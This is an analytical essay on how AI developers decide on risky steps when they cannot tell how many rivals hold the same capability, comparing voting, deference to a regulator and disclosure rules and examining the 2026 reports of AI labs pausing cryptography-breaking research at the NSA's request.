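People who are ambiguity-averse dislike risks whose probabilities they don't know. In one standard model, they consider a set of beliefs plausible, judge each option by the belief under which it does worst, and pick the option with the best worst case. The economists Dan Levin and Emre Ozdenoren applied this model to auctions in *Auctions with Uncertain Numbers of Bidders* (2004). When the highest bidder pays its own bid and each bidder has its own private value for the item, bidders in this model bid as if they faced the largest number of rivals they consider plausible, because each extra rival makes a given bid less likely to win.

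The worst case can lie at either end of the range of possible developer counts. If there are many AI developers, at least one will probably take a bad step. If there is only one and it holds back out of caution, a good step will be missed. For the example with 75% signals, the table gives the shared rule with the lowest worst-case loss, assuming that these two mistakes are equally bad and that the count could be anything from one up to some maximum.

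| Highest plausible count | Share of favourable signals acted on | Worst-case expected loss | Share if the highest count were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.367 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.416 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.472 | 0.02 |

Developers who prepare for any number of capable developers from one to nine should act more than twice as readily as if they knew there were nine, because they must also guard against being the only one.

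If the count has no upper limit, this method gives no guidance. Whatever share of favourable signals developers choose to act on, a large enough pool would almost certainly contain someone who acts, so every rule has a worst-case loss of 0.5, the same as never acting. But if taking a bad step is twice as bad as missing a good one, developers should act on 18% of favourable signals when the maximum is nine, and never act when there is no maximum. A rough upper bound from chip accounting is therefore useful even to a developer that cannot say how likely any particular count is.

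The method's weakness is that a single far-fetched belief can determine the result. If a developer raises the largest count it takes seriously from 20 to 100, its share falls from 34% to 11%, however unlikely it thinks the larger count is.

### A list that may be incomplete

*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines a decision from the Dark Forest argument, which holds that a civilisation that detects another should strike it at once. Dam considers an agent that wants to survive for as long as possible and has located one other agent nearby, which it can strike, collaborate with or leave alone. The agent's list of neighbours is an "open roster", meaning that there may always be others it has not detected. Dam finds that ten of sixteen earlier treatments of this decision assume a known set of players.

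Suppose one course is better than another as long as no unseen agent acts. Dam proves that it stays better, whatever else the agent believes, only while the probability that an unseen agent acts is at most

m / (m + a(n − 1)).

Time runs in steps, and n is the number of steps after the first. The agent's chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks it is a. The margin m is the number of extra steps the agent can expect to survive by taking the better course, if no unseen agent acts.

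The proof compares what the agent stands to gain with the most it could lose. If no unseen agent acts, the better course gains m steps. If one does, then in the worst case unseen agents attack after the better course and help after the other, and Dam shows that the agent can lose at most a(n − 1) steps this way. If w is the probability that an unseen agent acts, the better course is sure to remain better as long as (1 − w)m is at least w × a(n − 1), which gives the threshold. Since m is always smaller than a(n − 1), the threshold is below one half.

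In Dam's example, the neighbour is known to attack in every later step and succeeds 99% of the time. The agent's strike succeeds 90% of the time, a is 0.9, and there are two later steps. If no unseen agent acts, striking gives 2.63 expected steps and doing neither gives 1.91. The margin is 0.722, so the threshold is 0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9), or 0.445. An even chance that some unseen agent will act is therefore enough to undermine the case for striking, even though the neighbour is sure to attack. The threshold falls to 0.398 with six later steps and to 0.039 with two hundred, because unseen agents then have much longer to help or harm.

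Stronger assumptions can raise the threshold. If the agent knows everything about its neighbour and can rule out help from unseen agents, the threshold for collaborating can approach one. The thresholds for striking and for doing neither stay below one half.

Dam's result concerns agents seeking their own survival, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy. Unseen agents are dangerous in Dam's model because they may respond differently to different courses of action. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, by contrast, a hidden actor that takes the step makes the developer's own choice irrelevant, so that actor cannot make the better choice worse.

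A closer parallel is the case where a secret programme would react to what a developer does. Suppose publishing a result is better than withholding it by 1 unit if no secret programme reacts, and worse by 3 units if one uses the result to speed up its own work. Publishing is worthwhile only if the chance of such a reaction is below 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. The developer needs to estimate this chance but doesn't need to know how many secret programmes there are.

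### Norms for deferring, with one hidden actor

The norms for moral deference depend less on knowing the number of developers. However, Bostrom and colleagues point out that most of their remedies require actors to recognise that others could also act. A developer that wrongly thinks it is alone will see no reason to follow any of them.

To test these norms, suppose five known developers have 75% signals, and one hidden actor takes no part in the norms and follows its own signal.

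One norm is to let a single designated member decide for everyone. The members don't need to know how many they are, but each must be able to tell whether it is the designated one. If the designated member is whoever reached the capability first, the first public developer and a secret programme that got there earlier will both consider themselves designated, so the group will have two deciders. The chance that someone takes a bad step then rises from 25% to 44%, while the chance that the group misses a good step falls from 25% to 6%. The expected loss stays at 0.25 if the two mistakes are equally bad, but rises from 0.375 to 0.469 if taking a bad step is twice as bad as missing a good one.

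A majority vote needs a list of voters. When five developers vote according to their signals, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. If they abide by the result, their expected loss is 0.104, compared with the 0.288 they can achieve without communicating. But the hidden actor ignores the verdict, so someone takes a bad step 33% of the time and the expected loss rises to 0.177.

The voters can allow for a hidden actor by requiring a larger majority. If they are sure one exists, their verdict matters only when that actor holds back, which means its signal was unfavourable. That signal cancels one favourable vote, so a vote of three to two in favour leaves the evidence evenly balanced. Requiring four votes instead of three cuts the chance of a bad step from 33% to 26% but raises the chance of missing a good one from 3% to 9%. The expected loss is the same under both rules when the two mistakes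 are equally bad, but requiring four votes lowers it from 0.341 to 0.308 when a bad step is twice as bad. Voters need to know the number of hidden actors to choose the best size of majority, though not to use a simple majority.

In an imagined vote, each developer asks how the capable actors would vote and acts accordingly. A developer doesn't need to find the others or know exactly how many there are, so even a hidden actor could follow this norm without revealing itself. But the norm changes nothing in this example, because a developer with a favourable signal thinks the step is probably good and so expects most of the others to have favourable signals too. With five developers, it puts the chance of a majority in favour at 78%, so it goes ahead, as it would have without the imagined vote. An imagined vote can help only if developers know something about the others' opinions beyond what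 their own evidence suggests, for instance from a survey or from a record of having been more optimistic than their peers.

An actor can defer to an existing institution, such as a law or a regulator, without knowing how many other actors there are or who they are. Bostrom and colleagues mention news outlets that learn the name of a murder suspect who has not yet been charged. One outlet is enough to make the name public. If a law forbids publication, each outlet can obey it without knowing how many others have the name. The law fails if somebody outside its reach also has the name, and most regulators cannot reach a secret state AI programme.

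The table compares the norms, with the correction for a known count in the first row. It assumes that the regulator's verdicts are right 90% of the time and that all five known developers obey them.

| Rule for the five known developers | Needs the number? | Needs identities? | Someone takes a bad step: no hidden actor | Someone takes a bad step: one hidden actor | Expected loss: no hidden actor | Expected loss: one hidden actor |
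|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for a count of five | Yes | No | 43% | 57% | 0.288 | 0.305 |
| Designated member | No | Yes | 25% | 44% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Majority vote | No | Yes | 10% | 33% | 0.104 | 0.177 |
| Imagined vote | No | No | 76% | 82% | 0.382 | 0.411 |
| Regulator | No | No | 10% | 33% | 0.100 | 0.175 |

No rule for the known developers can bring the chance of a bad step below 25%, because the hidden actor takes a quarter of bad steps on its own. Even with the hidden actor present, voting and regulation do much better than the correction because they combine evidence or rely on better evidence, and the hidden actor removes only part of that advantage.

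The five known developers could publish their verdict, which would help if the hidden actor shares their aims, since secret programmes can read public statements. A majority against the step is evidence against it by about 8.7 to 1, which outweighs a favourable signal of 3 to 1. A hidden actor that wants the common good should therefore hold back after reading the verdict, and the expected loss falls back to 0.104. The five don't need to know how many hidden actors there are, or whether there are any. However, a programme under orders to go ahead would ignore the verdict, and publishing it would also reveal to everyone that the step is possible.

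### Getting the count from somebody who holds it

Developers could also report their capabilities in confidence to a body that tells each of them how many others have the same capability. In the earlier example, learning whether there were one or nine developers lowered the expected loss by about 0.08. The count would be a minimum, since secret programmes would not report, but missing a few developers does little harm unless there are very few in total.

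A body that can collect reports from developers can usually collect their judgments too, and the judgments are far more useful, as the majority vote among five developers showed. The body could hold such a vote without revealing any developer's name to the others. I think holding a vote is better than publishing a count, at least among developers with shared aims. Competitors may respond to the count by cutting back on safety, as in the race model, so the body may have to withhold it from them.

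A developer without the capability could falsely report having it to learn how many rivals do. The body could prevent this by requiring a demonstration before it discloses anything. This is easy for some capabilities. For example, a developer that can break a cipher can solve a fresh test problem without revealing its method. A claim to lack the capability is much harder to verify, because a developer can fail a test on purpose. Inspectors would have to look for unreported work instead, subject to the detection limits described earlier.

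Public disclosure reaches everyone, including hidden actors that would never report, but it may also create new ones. Suppose a rival is considering a project that would cost $100 million and be worth $300 million if it succeeded. The project is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one third. A rival that puts the chance at 20% will not begin, but it may change its mind when another developer announces success, even if the announcement gives no technical detail.

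If the five developers who vote publish a verdict against the step, this helps if it restrains a hidden actor that would otherwise have followed its own signal, but does harm if it prompts someone new to acquire the capability and ignore the verdict. In the example the two effects are equal in size, so the developers should publish if the first is more likely than the second.

### The encryption discoveries of 2026

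In late 2026, US agencies held information about several developers that those developers may not have had about one another. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios report of 6 December, describes private conversations that began in the summer. At least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work.

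Accounts of the pause differ. According to VandeHei, it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two anonymous sources who said all three had complied. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had almost stopped in November. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026) says the New York Times described a narrower arrangement, in which the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team at each company that would coordinate with the agency. Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing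 AI* (2026) recounts that on 8 December the NSA pushed back on the reports of a pause.

The public does not know what each company knew about the others during these months. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and were withholding the exact timelines of the discoveries. They did not say when either had learned of the other's findings, or whether officials had told them. Google did not join the statement, and no public account describes what it knew about the other two.

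Press reports narrow the possibilities only slightly. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Anthropic found a flaw in elliptic curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November. OpenAI might have found the flaw independently, or it might have heard rumours that there was something to find. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* mentions vague social media posts by employees and researchers' claims to have seen the findings.

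By 2 December, the companies certainly knew that they were not alone. In a public warning that day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*, 2026). SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI. From the plural "companies", any reader, including a hidden actor, could tell that at least two companies had made such discoveries.

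Two laboratories found the flaw about a month apart, which is also evidence that others could find it. Suppose every laboratory with comparable models has the same chance of finding it, and that every value of that chance seemed equally likely beforehand. Two successes in two attempts would then put a third laboratory's chance at 75%. This is probably too high, because laboratories that looked and found nothing would not have announced it, and because OpenAI may have had a hint.

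Deferring to the government meant that the three companies did not need to know how many of them there were. If all three paused whenever the NSA asked, they and the government together counted as at most one actor. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed this kind of deference. Geo News quotes him as calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and saying that the government was right to take charge of decisions about it.

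The arrangement did not bind anyone abroad. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would freely do the research that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the Reuters sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. By those figures, the pause would have used up about two thirds of the lead. But the estimates are for models in general, and a Chinese laboratory could be much closer or much further behind on this particular problem.

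The NSA is also an unusual body to keep the count, because it breaks codes itself. It may already have known about some of the weaknesses, which would make it one of the capable actors it was counting. VandeHei notes that some of its best tools have long been highly classified. According to Reuters, the agency was considering a requirement that it see any significant AI-assisted code-breaking results first. That would improve its count of American discoveries, but companies could reasonably wonder whether it would use their reports to protect encryption or to break it. A body that doesn't break codes would have less of a conflict, though VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the expertise to handle an encryption crisis.

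The companies and the government eventually chose partial disclosure. People who run computer systems needed a warning so they could move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, but the companies did not publish their methods or name the affected algorithms. After the announcement, Google and Mozilla sped up their moves, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought theirs forward to the first half of 2027.

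Even so, the joint statement gave rivals some help. It confirmed that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, that AI models had helped find them, and that they did not affect the new post-quantum standards. Rivals could therefore rule out one large area of search. By 7 December, the New York Times report had also named elliptic curves. The companies' restraint about their methods may still have slowed others down, but anyone deciding whether to look for the flaw now knew it existed.

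Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This supports warning the public early, since people can replace vulnerable encryption whether there is one hidden code-breaker or twenty. It is a weaker argument for continuing the research, which could show defenders which systems to replace first but would also create more detailed methods that someone could steal. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might do so.
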